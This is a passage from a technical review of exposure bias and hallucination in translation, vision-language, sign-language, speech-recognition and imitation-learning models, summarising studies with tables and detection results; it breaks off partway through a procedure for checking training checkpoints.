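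The table gives hallucination rates in the unfamiliar domains, with average BLEU scores in brackets. Label smoothing is a common technique that stops a model from assigning too much probability to its predictions.

| Training | $k = 1$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28% (8.9) | 35% (9.7) | 37% (9.3) |
| The same, then minimum risk training | 24% (9.1) | 29% (10.2) | 33% (9.9) |
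| Teacher forcing with label smoothing | 27% (10.6) | 33% (11.2) | 39% (9.4) |
| The same, then minimum risk training | 24% (11.3) | 26% (12.0) | 32% (10.9) |

Hallucinations become more common as the beam widens, but more than a quarter of the translations from the teacher-forced systems are hallucinations even when the search keeps only one candidate, so wide search is not the main cause. The rates for $k = 1$ and $k = 50$ come from 200 translations per system and each have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single difference.

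### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training lets the model write whole translations and scores them. For each source sentence, Wang and Sennrich sampled four candidates from the model and computed how far each was from the reference. The objective is the expected distance, called the risk:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{\tilde{y} \in S(x)} \tilde{p}(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y), \qquad \tilde{p}(\tilde{y} \mid x) = \frac{p(\tilde{y} \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

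$S(x)$ is the set of candidates, $\Delta$ is one minus a sentence-level version of BLEU, and $\alpha$ controls how much the most probable candidates dominate. To see what training does to one candidate, differentiate the risk:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \log p(\tilde{y} \mid x)} = \alpha\,\tilde{p}(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\big(\Delta(\tilde{y}, y) - \mathcal{R}\big)$$

Training makes a candidate more probable if its distance is below the average and less probable if it is above. Suppose a faithful candidate has a distance of 0.4 and an equally probable fluent hallucination has a distance of 0.9. The average is 0.65, so training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. Both are good English, so the model can learn to tell them apart only by using the source. It also learns to do this when continuing prefixes it wrote itself, including bad ones.

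Using this objective after ordinary training reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29% without label smoothing and from 33% to 26% with it. Both reductions were measured at a beam size of 4 and were statistically significant. BLEU rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points in the unfamiliar domains but hardly changed on the familiar medical texts. Exposure bias may therefore harm output without affecting scores on familiar material.

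Most of the hallucinations remained, however, and Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is only partly responsible. Even the improvement may not come entirely from reducing exposure bias, because besides changing the prefixes, minimum risk training directly penalises unfaithful translations to which the model assigns high probability. Teacher forcing trains the model only on correct translations.

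In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) adapted a translation model to a new domain by training it on its own samples. When every sample received the same reward, BLEU did not improve on its original 20.35. Minimum risk training, which rewarded samples for resembling the reference, raised it to 27.08. Training on its own output was not enough, and the model also needed to learn which outputs were good. Much of the gain must be ordinary adaptation, since the rewards came from reference translations in the new domain. In a familiar domain, the same method added only about half a point. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not measure hallucinations.

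### What a wrong prefix does to the source's share

If exposure bias causes hallucination by making the model rely too much on the prefix, attribution should show it. Voita and colleagues tested this in English-to-French translation by giving the model the beginnings of unrelated French sentences as prefixes. At every position, the source contributed far less to the prediction than it did with correct prefixes, even when the prefix was a single unrelated token. The remaining source contribution was spread widely over the source tokens.

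They then compared training methods and found that, with unrelated prefixes, the model given minimum risk training had the highest source share and concentrated it on the fewest tokens. They also tried word dropout, here replacing 10% of training tokens with random ones. Dropout in the target text raised the source share, while dropout in the source lowered it. A model apparently relies less on whichever text was unreliable in training. The random tokens don't resemble the model's own mistakes, so target-side dropout may work mainly by making the prefix less useful.

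The source's share was higher when the model continued its own ordinary translations than when it continued the reference translations. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model's translations are easier to continue because they contain fewer rare words, have simpler syntax and follow the source's word order more closely. Ordinary output therefore doesn't make the model rely less on the source, but an occasional prefix that doesn't fit the source can.

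The drop after unrelated prefixes could also come from mismatched training pairs, which teach a model to rely less on the source once the prefix contradicts it. Repeating the test with models trained on carefully cleaned pairs would help distinguish this explanation from exposure bias.

### Evidence that errors do not pile up

Translations often get worse from beginning to end, as they would if each mistake led to further mistakes. But Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) found in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* that the order of writing is not the main reason. They trained some models to write from left to right and others from right to left, then scored each half of the translations separately. The table shows the BLEU scores for English to German.

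| Order of writing | Half of the sentence | Free-running generation | Correct prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Left | 7.90 | 9.43 |
| Left to right | Right | 6.60 | 8.36 |
| Right to left | Left | 7.11 | 10.71 |
| Right to left | Right | 6.45 | 8.37 |

The left half was better in every comparison, even when the model wrote it last. German-to-English and English-to-Chinese translation showed the same pattern, but in Japanese the right half was always better. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sentence structure. English tends to put the main subject first and add details afterwards, while Japanese puts the details first. Common and predictable word sequences accordingly appeared more often in the left half of English sentences and the right half of Japanese ones.

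Error propagation still has some effect in these results, since correct prefixes helped the half written second more than the half written first, whichever half that was. Wu and colleagues therefore call the role of error propagation overstated but real. Their test may even exaggerate it, because a correct prefix both removes mistakes and shows which of several good wordings the reference uses, and the second benefit grows as the prefix gets longer. BLEU would therefore rise even if the model's own prefix had been a good translation.

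He et al. tested language models trained on Wikipedia by having them continue either real text or their own output. If errors accumulated, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the gap should have grown with longer prefixes. The gap was about 1% on automatic measures and did not grow between 20 and 60 tokens. Human raters gave the two kinds of continuation nearly equal marks for quality on a five-point scale (3.61 and 3.59 after 60 tokens). The model even produced fairly good text after a prefix whose words were in random order, and the remaining damage faded as it wrote more, which He et al. call self-recovery.

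Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reach the opposite conclusion. They find that errors do accumulate, that this leads to poor text, and that perplexity fails to reveal it. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a modified version of their measure, which compares the total error $R(l)$ over $l$ freely generated tokens with the total expected if there were no exposure bias, $l\,\epsilon(l)$:

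$$\text{excess error} = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%$$

The division matters because accumulated error grows with length whether or not errors compound. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that, for a vision-language model, the gap in accumulated error between free-running generation and teacher forcing widens as responses get longer. A constant difference at every token would also widen this gap.

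The results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish recovering fluency from returning to the input. The models of He and colleagues had no source to translate, so they could recover only fluency. A translation system that ignored its source after every mistake could still pass such a test by producing fluent English like "Do not drive or use machines". He and colleagues note that a model that ignores all context would pass easily. Their results are therefore compatible with the drop in the source's share after an unrelated prefix.

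Averages can also hide rare failures. If 1 to 2% of translations in a familiar domain are hallucinations, they barely affect the average score. Early mistakes are likely to be more common in an unfamiliar domain. A direct test would correct half of the mistakes a translation model makes naturally, then measure how much the source helps predict the words that follow corrected and uncorrected mistakes, inside and outside the training domain.

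In some tasks, earlier mistakes do reduce later accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested language models on a long task with many turns and varied the share of errors in their history. Accuracy fell as that share rose, by more than the length of the history alone would explain, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticises a cruder argument, that if each token is wrong with probability $e$, a text of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. This holds only if errors are independent, but a model that attends to its earlier output may repeat a mistake or correct it.

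### Long descriptions

Vision-language models name more non-existent objects towards the end of a long description. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose that this happens because the continuation has to be coherent with the earlier text, avoid repetition and complete the description, so the model adds plausible objects once it runs out of ones it recognises. Another possible reason is that errors accumulate as the description grows, but they argue that length itself is not the cause.

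They tested this with three models and 500 photographs. In one experiment, they cropped each photograph to about a third of its area. In another, they added two sentences describing the photograph to the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinated objects appear earlier in the response, as we would expect if the model had less left to describe. The cropping result is the better evidence, because adding sentences to the prompt also lengthens the text before the response, and an effect of total length could produce the same shift.

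Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each photograph. About 70% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in more than one response, even though the preceding text differed. This fits a language prior that makes the same absent objects likely for the same kind of scene. It counts against a simple account in which one chance mistake leads to the next, because chance mistakes should vary from response to response.

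Zheng and colleagues also found that low attention to the image was a weak indicator of hallucinated objects, though it should identify them if models hallucinate because they stop attending to the image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the image's share of attention scored 45, 57 and 64 in the three models, while an object's position in the response scored about 71 in all three. Hallucinated objects differed more clearly in where the attention went, since their attention patterns were unusually similar to one another.

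### Long reasoning

Written reasoning puts even more text between the image and the answer. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) found that attention to the image declined markedly after about 20% of the tokens. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports a decline to negligible levels. Both papers call this visual forgetting, and it resembles the falling dependence on the image that Favero and colleagues measured in captions. *Mitigating Visual Context Degradation in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) counted how often a model's reasoning mentioned something new from the image, and found many such mentions at the start and few later on.

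None of this proves that the model has lost information it needs. Once a model has written down the relevant facts, it has nothing new to mention, and Osaka and colleagues found that it may no longer need the image.

A stronger test replaces the image during the reasoning. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) kept between 0 and 100% of a model's reasoning about one image, swapped in another image and tested whether the model took account of the change. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking succeeded 88.8% of the time with none of the earlier reasoning and 34.1% with all of it. Varying the phrase that introduced a second look, such as "Wait, let me look at the image again", made little difference. The model had the new image and could interpret it, so the earlier text must have caused the drop. But images don't normally change halfway through a task, so a model has some reason to rely on its earlier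 description. The experiment shows that the text can override the image, but not how often this causes errors when the image stays the same.

The effect of written reasoning on accuracy depends on the task. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested 17 models on 13 datasets and found that asking for written reasoning consistently made spatial judgements worse. A test without images suggested that the models had invented visual details from the language prior. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the models they were built from, and all eight hallucinated more on five perception benchmarks. Those models had also received further training, so the length of their reasoning may not be the cause. *Remember-R1* (2026) notes that longer reasoning can help on mathematics, logic and documents. In such tasks,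 the benefit of working through the steps may outweigh the harm from relying less on the image.

Making the model look at the image again may recover some of what it loses. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, reinserting the image at regular intervals or adding a sentence such as "I have to look back" sharply increased attention to the image and improved results. But *ReGround* (2026) finds that the benefit of looking again depends on how well the model diagnoses what went wrong.

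### Policies that copy their last action

A similar failure occurs in robotics, where it is easy to observe. In imitation learning, a policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions) learns to predict what an expert would do. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car at a red light. The expert brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action predicts every action correctly except the switch from braking to accelerating. When the policy drives by itself, it keeps repeating its own braking and never starts.

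A driving policy trained to imitate an expert may repeat its previous action instead of responding to a traffic light, which researchers call the copycat problem. The previous action plays the role of the prefix, and the traffic light is the part of the input that should matter. To test for copying, the researchers measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one in six simulated control tasks. In all six, the learned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, the error in predicting the policy's actions was one-eighth of the error for the expert's.

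Wen and colleagues then trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. The second network also received the next action, so the training did not penalize the policy for keeping information that helped predict that action. The table shows the effect in Hopper, where the expert's reward was 1,780.

| Policy | Error in predicting the expert's actions on test data | Reward when acting |
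|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00089 | 293 |
| Trained to discard excess information about the previous action | 0.00948 | 683 |

The ordinary policy predicted the expert's actions more than ten times as accurately but earned less than half the reward. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) stress in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* that this isn't overfitting, because the error is low on both training and validation data. Validation uses the expert's history, just as teacher forcing uses the correct prefix, so both can hide the same kind of failure.

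*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) presents a driving benchmark that pairs the same one second of a car's history with several destinations, which may require the car to turn, change lanes or go straight. A planner that only extends the car's past movement can't reach all of them. The design resembles a contrastive test in translation, where the same opening words need different continuations depending on the source sentence.

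The parallel isn't exact, because a robot's actions change what it sees next, whereas a translation never changes its source. But the control experiments can separate two remedies that minimum risk training combines. DAgger trains the policy on its own mistakes by letting it act and having an expert label the situations it reaches. The method of Wen and colleagues uses only the expert's recordings and makes the shortcut harder to use. In Hopper, their full method earned a reward of 1,086, close to the 978 and 1,120 that DAgger reached with 100 and 1,000 expert labels. In a walking task, however, DAgger with 1,000 labels did far better (2,170 against 1,296). Reducing reliance on past actions can therefore help even if the policy never trains on its own mistakes, but training on those mistakes may add a good deal.

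Applying DAgger to text requires a correct continuation for every flawed prefix. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) gets these continuations without extra work in a multi-step search task, where a wrongly retrieved passage stays in the query at every later step. The full set of correct passages is known, so the right next choice is clear even after a mistake. For a partly wrong translation, the correct continuation isn't already known. Minimum risk training avoids the need for one by scoring only the finished text.

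## How far does ignoring the input explain hallucination?

A common explanation of hallucination is that the decoder has stopped using its input and is acting as a language model. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that when the sound provides little evidence, the language prior dominates in the speech recogniser Whisper, and the decoder writes fluent text because that is what it learned to do. Zolkepli doesn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, the input should contribute less to hallucinated text than to other text, a detector that measures this contribution should find hallucinations, and making a model rely more on its input should make hallucinations rarer.

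### What the source contributes to hallucinated translations

The early evidence came from attention weights. According to Xu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2018) caused hallucinations in recurrent translation models by inserting a random token into the source. During these hallucinations, the models' attention stayed on a few source tokens.

In the hallucinations that Xu and colleagues produced by altering the source, the source's total share of relevance was slightly higher, whereas ignoring the input should have lowered it. But relevance propagation also showed two symptoms of hallucination. Relevance was concentrated on fewer source tokens, especially at the beginning of the sentence, and its distribution hardly changed as the translation grew. In normal translations, the model draws on different source words as it goes along.

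They then built a detector from these two symptoms, a tiny classifier with nine input features, and tested it on natural hallucinations in unfamiliar kinds of text. Annotators had labelled 300 of the 831 test translations as detached. The AUC, a common score for detectors, is the percentage of pairs of one hallucination and one other translation in which the detector ranks the hallucination as more suspicious, so 50 is chance. The detector scored 91.4 for German to English and 96.5 for English to Chinese. The same features computed from attention weights scored only about 70.

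The detector works even though none of its nine features measures how much the model relied on the source overall, relative to the prefix. A model can apparently draw heavily on its source and still fail to translate it, because it keeps returning to the same few source words. Such a model isn't following the source, but it isn't running purely as a language model either.

### Detectors on ordinary text

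Altered sentences and unfamiliar subjects make hallucinations more common, but they may also produce different kinds of hallucination. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) searched for hallucinations in ordinary text. They trained a German-to-English model on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate the rest. They used ten automatic methods to pick out suspicious translations, and professional translators annotated 3,415 of them.

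About 60% of these translations were correct, and 294 were hallucinations. Of those, 86 repeated words or phrases, 118 were fully detached from the source, and 90 were strongly but not fully detached. In one fully detached case, a sentence about opening a room's windows to enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

One of the ten methods flagged translations in which the model attended heavily to the source's end-of-sentence marker. Nearly all the translations it flagged were correct, although researchers had often taken such attention as a sign that a model was ignoring its source. This fits Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that models attend to such tokens whenever predicting a word requires little information from the source.

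The best method that didn't need a reference translation was also the simplest, the average log-probability of the translation's $L$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The success of output probability in detecting hallucinations is compatible with the language-model explanation. In the systems of Bugliarello and colleagues, predicting a sentence took nearly three times as many bits without the source as with it, so a decoder that ignores its source should usually be less certain. But difficult sentences and rare words also lower the probability. In the test by Xu and colleagues, probability detected hallucinations no better than chance, because faithful translations with rare words scored low and some hallucinations made of common words scored high.

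Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested the source's share as a hallucination detector on the annotated translations. They computed it with ALTI+ and averaged it over all tokens. The table compares it with log-probability and with two models outside the translation system. LaBSE compares the meanings of source and translation, and COMET-QE estimates translation quality. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

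| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9% | 93.5 | 31.0% |
| Source share | 84.9 | 12.5% | 98.7 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9% | 98.5 | 70.3% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2% | 66.1 | 6.0% |

The source's share is an excellent detector of fully detached translations, with more than twice the precision of log-probability, but it is hardly better than log-probability at detecting hallucinations in general. About 9% of the annotated translations are hallucinations, so a precision of 12.5% is not much better than flagging at random. Fully detached translations make up only 40% of the hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues counted.

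Averaging over tokens may explain part of this difference, as Dale and colleagues suggest. Suppose the source's share is 60% for ordinary tokens and 30% for hallucinated ones. A fully detached translation then averages 30%, but one with a third of its tokens hallucinated averages 50%, which could look normal. The strongly detached translations did fall into two groups, one scoring like full hallucinations and the other like ordinary errors.

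The translations used for the table were selected with ten methods, including log-probability, which could distort log-probability's score in either direction. Hallucinations that none of the ten methods flagged are probably missing from the sample.

It is also unclear why the source's share was low in this study but slightly high in the hallucinations that Xu and colleagues examined. The two teams used different attribution methods, which can give different results even for the same kind of token. One team also studied natural hallucinations, while the other produced them by altering the source. Running both methods on both collections would show which difference matters.

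Even when the source's share is low, ignoring the source may not have caused the hallucination. Voita and colleagues found that an unrelated prefix lowers the source's share of whatever follows. So if a model goes wrong in its first few words for some other reason, the source's share will be low for the rest of the translation. Averaging the share over the whole sentence can't distinguish the two cases, but measuring it just before the first unsupported word might.

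Dale and colleagues also used the source's share to repair translations. After flagging a suspicious translation, they generated several alternatives and kept the one with the highest share. This worked about as well as choosing with COMET-QE. The result is only weak evidence for the third prediction, because choosing among finished translations doesn't change how the model uses its source.

### Large language models that copy their examples

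Zaranis and colleagues measured how well low source share detects fully detached hallucinations in Tower and Llama-2, the large language models that translated with examples in their prompt. Another language model, Llama-3-70B, labelled the hallucinations. In Tower, the AUC was 97.3 from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian. In Llama-2, it was 52.3, close to chance.

The measure seems to have scored high on Tower but failed on Llama-2 because Tower's hallucinations were usually exact copies of a translation from the prompt, whereas Llama-2's were not. We can therefore learn little about the language prior from the high scores for Tower.

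### Blaming a component

If the decoder overrides a good representation of the source, the encoder should work normally during a hallucination. Yan, Meng and Zhou examined this in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022), using an English-to-German model trained on news and tested on TED talks. They froze the model and trained simple classifiers to predict the words of the reference translation from each encoder layer, using the model's cross-attention to align the two languages. They compared the classifiers' accuracy on the whole test set with their accuracy on 652 sentences whose translations they classed as hallucinations.

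Accuracy was 39.0% overall and 28.6% on the hallucinated sentences at the word embeddings, before the encoder has processed any context, and 43.4% and 31.5% at the last encoder layer. Most of the gap was therefore present before the decoder was involved. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model already represents these source words poorly in its embeddings.

The way sentences were selected could also produce this gap. A translation counted as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the reference. But some references are very free or wrong, so even a good translation may share few words with them, and no classifier could predict their words well from the source. Human labels would avoid this problem.

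They also measured how well each decoder layer predicted the reference words, then removed that layer's self-attention (which reads the prefix) or its cross-attention (which reads the source). The table gives the results for the last two layers.

| Decoder layer | Removed | All sentences | Hallucinated sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing | 59.0% | 47.7% | 11.3 |
| 5 | Self-attention | 35.8% | 24.2% | 11.6 |
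| 5 | Cross-attention | 23.3% | 21.5% | 1.8 |
| 6 | Nothing | 68.0% | 55.3% | 12.7 |
| 6 | Self-attention | 23.4% | 17.0% | 6.4 |
| 6 | Cross-attention | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that hallucination mainly affects cross-attention and hardly affects self-attention. Layer 5 is better evidence for this than layer 6, where accuracy without cross-attention is so low that there is little room for a gap. But cross-attention supplies the information about the source, so removing it will shrink the disadvantage of any sentence that is hard to translate, whatever the reason. The gap would disappear in the same way if cross-attention worked perfectly and the fault were in the encoder.

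The decoder also received the reference translation as its prefix, so the experiment measures how the model handles difficult sentences rather than its behavior while hallucinating. With that prefix, the last layer still correctly predicted 55% of the words in sentences the model had supposedly hallucinated.

### Masking the video in sign-language translation

In *Grounding or Guessing?*, Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of system that translate videos of German and Chinese sign language. One learns with the help of glosses, which are written labels for individual signs, and the other learns to translate directly from video.

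For each output token, they measured how far the decoder's internal state turned when they masked the video. They also compared the token's probability with the correct video, with no video and with a video of something else. One of their signals is the margin

$$m_t = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log \max\big\{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}),\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x')\big\}$$

where $x'$ is the mismatched video. A token counts as dependent on the video only if it is less likely under both alternatives. They combined these signals with a few others into one score per token, then averaged the lowest tenth of the scores in each sentence so that a few guessed words would not disappear in the average.

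| Data and system | Video-based score (AUC) | Best text-only signal | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, with glosses | 80.3 | 72.9 | 86.5 |
| German, with glosses | 82.7 | 63.9 | 89.9 |
| Chinese, without glosses | 95.1 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| German, without glosses | 91.8 | 92.6 | 94.0 |

The video-based score is clearly better for systems trained with glosses. For systems trained without them, which hallucinate more, it is slightly worse than the best signal computed from the model's ordinary word probabilities. If ignoring the video were the main cause of hallucination, we would expect measuring how much a system uses the video to help most in the systems trained without glosses. The comparison is imperfect because the video-based score also includes the token's ordinary probability.

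The labels are a larger problem. An automatic measure labels a sentence as a hallucination if it detects even one unsupported content word. On the Chinese data with glosses, a signal with an AUC of only 61 had an average precision of 98%. Since a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of sentences labelled as hallucinations, the measure must have given nearly every sentence that label. The study therefore detects translation errors of all kinds, not just output detached from the video.

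Hamidullah and colleagues give better evidence that the systems without glosses use the video less. When they masked the video, the internal states of these systems changed direction less, and many of their tokens were almost as likely without the correct video. Part of this difference may arise because these systems split words into smaller fragments, and the end of a word is often predictable from its beginning. In selected examples, the researchers also forced translations to begin with the German words for "from the". The system without glosses continued with a plausible weather forecast that ignored the signing, while the system with glosses soon returned to the forecast in the video.

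### Whisper on recordings without speech

Recordings without speech are useful for testing the language-model explanation because any words in the transcript must be wrong. UrbanSound8K contains 8,732 short clips of city sounds such as engines and jackhammers. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) found that Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 99.97% of them. The text was just "so" in 55.2% of cases and longer than five tokens in 8.5%.

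Reported hallucination rates for the same model vary widely because studies count different things. Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech and can use that estimate to discard its transcript.

| Study | Clips | What counts as a hallucination | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | City sounds | Any text | 99.97% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | City sounds | Text left after the no-speech filter | 76.08% |
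| Zolkepli | Room noise | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Zolkepli | Room noise | Output containing words | 61.9% |

Conformer-CTC, a different type of recogniser, wrote text for only 13.52% of the city-sound clips. It predicts its output from the sound without using the words it has already written, so it has no comparable language-model decoder. This result supports the explanation, although the two recognisers also differ in their training data.

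Wang and colleagues then looked for which part of the decoder was responsible. Each layer has 20 self-attention heads, which read the prefix in parallel. Masking heads 1, 6 and 11 reduced the hallucination rate from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised word errors on clear English speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. When they instead retrained these heads on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts, the hallucination rate fell to 15.51% and word errors rose only to 2.19%.

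The paper describes this as three of 20 heads causing over 75% of the hallucinations. But the retraining changed heads 1, 6 and 11 in all 32 decoder layers, or 96 of 640 heads, and the masking apparently also applied to every layer. Heads with the same number in different layers don't necessarily have the same function. Masking heads 1 and 11 together also helped less than masking head 1 alone, so their effects didn't simply add up.

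A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it has learned to output nothing. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder on the same recordings, the hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on real speech rose to 100%. Zolkepli found a milder case in a Malay version of Whisper whose training included recordings without speech. It produced words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for its base model, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, down from 68.0%.

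To prevent this, Zolkepli synthesised speech for phrases that Whisper often invents and trained models to transcribe it, alongside non-speech recordings with empty transcripts. The models then needed the audio to determine whether a phrase such as "thank you for watching" had been spoken. Zolkepli compared 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the synthesised phrases. Including them reduced invented words on real recordings without voices in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

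This is the best evidence here for the third prediction, because a general preference for silence couldn't improve both results. It is still indirect, because Zolkepli did not measure input reliance, and adding the spoken phrases also reduced the share of empty transcripts in the training data from 77% to 47%.

### Lost or overruled?

Whisper might transcribe engine noise as words because its encoder didn't detect the absence of speech, or because its decoder ignored that information. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, looked for signs of hallucination in the encoder, which doesn't receive the text. They counted a clip without speech as a hallucination if its transcript would have passed Whisper's own filters. Simple classifiers using the encoder's states predicted these hallucinations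 with an AUC of 74 to 80, averaged over layers, and did better in later layers.

Aparin and colleagues then changed the encoder's states while the model was running. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few active features. Shifting 25 of these features in the small model's last encoder layer reduced the hallucination rate from 72.63% to 14.11%. Word errors on clear English speech rose from 3.50% to 4.45%, but character errors in Chinese rose from 22–27% to 79–93%. They attribute the increase in Chinese errors partly to the autoencoder's lack of Chinese training data.

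These results count against the idea that the decoder ignores the encoder, because changing the encoder's output would then have no effect. But they don't show that the encoder represented the clips as free of speech. The classifiers separated speech-free clips that led to hallucinations from speech-free clips that didn't. They may have detected that the encoder represents some noises as more like speech, in which case the decoder would be following a misleading representation. A better test would train a classifier to separate speech from other sounds and check whether it still labels the clips that led to hallucinations as free of speech.

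The decoder provides stronger evidence that the language prior overrules information about the input. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* estimates which directions in the decoder's states distinguish clips that trigger text from clips that don't, and removes those components. In large-v3, doing this for every recording reduced the hallucination rate on city sounds from 76.08% to 0.87%. It also made the model reject 10.50% of clear speech recordings, which is a serious drawback. But the decoder must still have had information that separated noise from speech, because an indiscriminate push towards silence would not reject 99% of noises and only a tenth of speech.

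Whisper's unmodified estimate of the probability that a clip contains no speech supports the same conclusion. By default, the filter discards a transcript when this probability exceeds 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 in the medium-sized model reduced the average hallucination rate on three collections from 29.49% to 13.08%, while rejecting only 0.80% of real speech. For many of the hallucinations, the estimate therefore indicated that speech might be absent but was too low for the default filter to discard the text.

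Hallucinations in real speech are harder to assign to one part of the model. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used 3,611 Whisper transcripts of business calls. Annotators had found hallucinations, not just misheard words, in 23.8% of them. Classifiers detected these hallucinations with an AUC of 87.5 using the decoder's self-attention outputs and 86.1 using its cross-attention outputs, a difference well within the variation between test runs. If hallucination came from the prefix alone, we might expect the self-attention outputs to predict it better. But each layer passes its results to the next, so information from the prefix and the audio soon mixes.

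### Hallucinations with other causes

Some hallucinations come from misreading the input. Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog". Nobody spoke those words, but the model evidently used the sound. Xu and colleagues' detector missed some translations in which the model had misread long stretches of rare or unfamiliar words, because the source contributed to those translations in a fairly normal way.

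Copying, as in Tower, is a separate cause of hallucination. Models can also learn wrong outputs from their training data. In the experiments of Raunak and colleagues with repeated mismatched pairs, the model needed the source sentence to retrieve the wrong target. They also link memorised rare training examples to some of the hallucinations that appear after small changes to the source. Aparin and colleagues suggest a similar origin for Whisper's hallucinations, because its training data came from the internet and may pair music or silence with arbitrary text. Zolkepli found that 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on a set of recordings without voices exactly matched a phrase on a list of known Whisper hallucinations. Such a phrase could come from the language prior or from a learned link between noise and that phrase, and it is impossible to tell which from the text alone.

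The explanation also doesn't cover additions that are true but unsupported. Suppose a captioning model recognises the Eiffel Tower in a photograph and adds that it opened in 1889. The date is correct, but nothing in the picture shows it, so the caption contains a hallucination. An ablation test would still show that the model relied heavily on its input, because it would have been unlikely to mention the date without the photograph. Measuring the input's influence would therefore miss this kind of hallucination, so a detector has to check whether the input supports the statement.

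## How can the failure be caught during training?

Researchers have run most of the tests described so far after training, when the only remedy may be to retrain the model. Engineers get little warning of the failure from the scores they normally watch during training.

### Why the usual scores can all improve

The training loss falls as the model learns the language of its targets, whether or not it learns to use the input. Validation loss, computed on examples kept out of training, shows when a model has memorised its training texts, but it also falls as the model learns the language, because that knowledge helps it predict new texts too. Teacher-forced accuracy also rises, because a better language model is better at predicting the next token from the correct preceding tokens.

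In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small vision-language models on raw pixels, without a separate vision encoder. Between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, one model's loss on held-out document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats per token. Replacing the documents with uniform grey images never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all of the improvement came from better language modeling rather than from using the images.

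Accuracy was just as misleading. Under teacher forcing, a similar model with a pretrained encoder ranked the correct digit first 89.9% of the time in answers about documents, and it still did so 62.4% of the time when given a grey image.

Ignoring an informative image raises the lowest training loss a model can reach, so Ahmed and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the loss cannot identify whether a model uses the image. But a single loss curve isn't enough to tell, because the person watching it doesn't know how low the loss should get.

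In speech synthesis, the prefix is even more useful for predicting what comes next. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Maximizing Mutual Information for Tacotron* that a synthesiser can get a small training error by copying the previous frame of correct audio, without using the text it is supposed to read aloud.

### A procedure for each checkpoint

The following procedure needs only the ordinary loss function and a fixed validation set of pairs that the model hasn't trained on.

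1. Train a language model on the targets alone, with the same tokens and a similar size, and record its best validation loss.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the conditional model's validation loss with the matched inputs.
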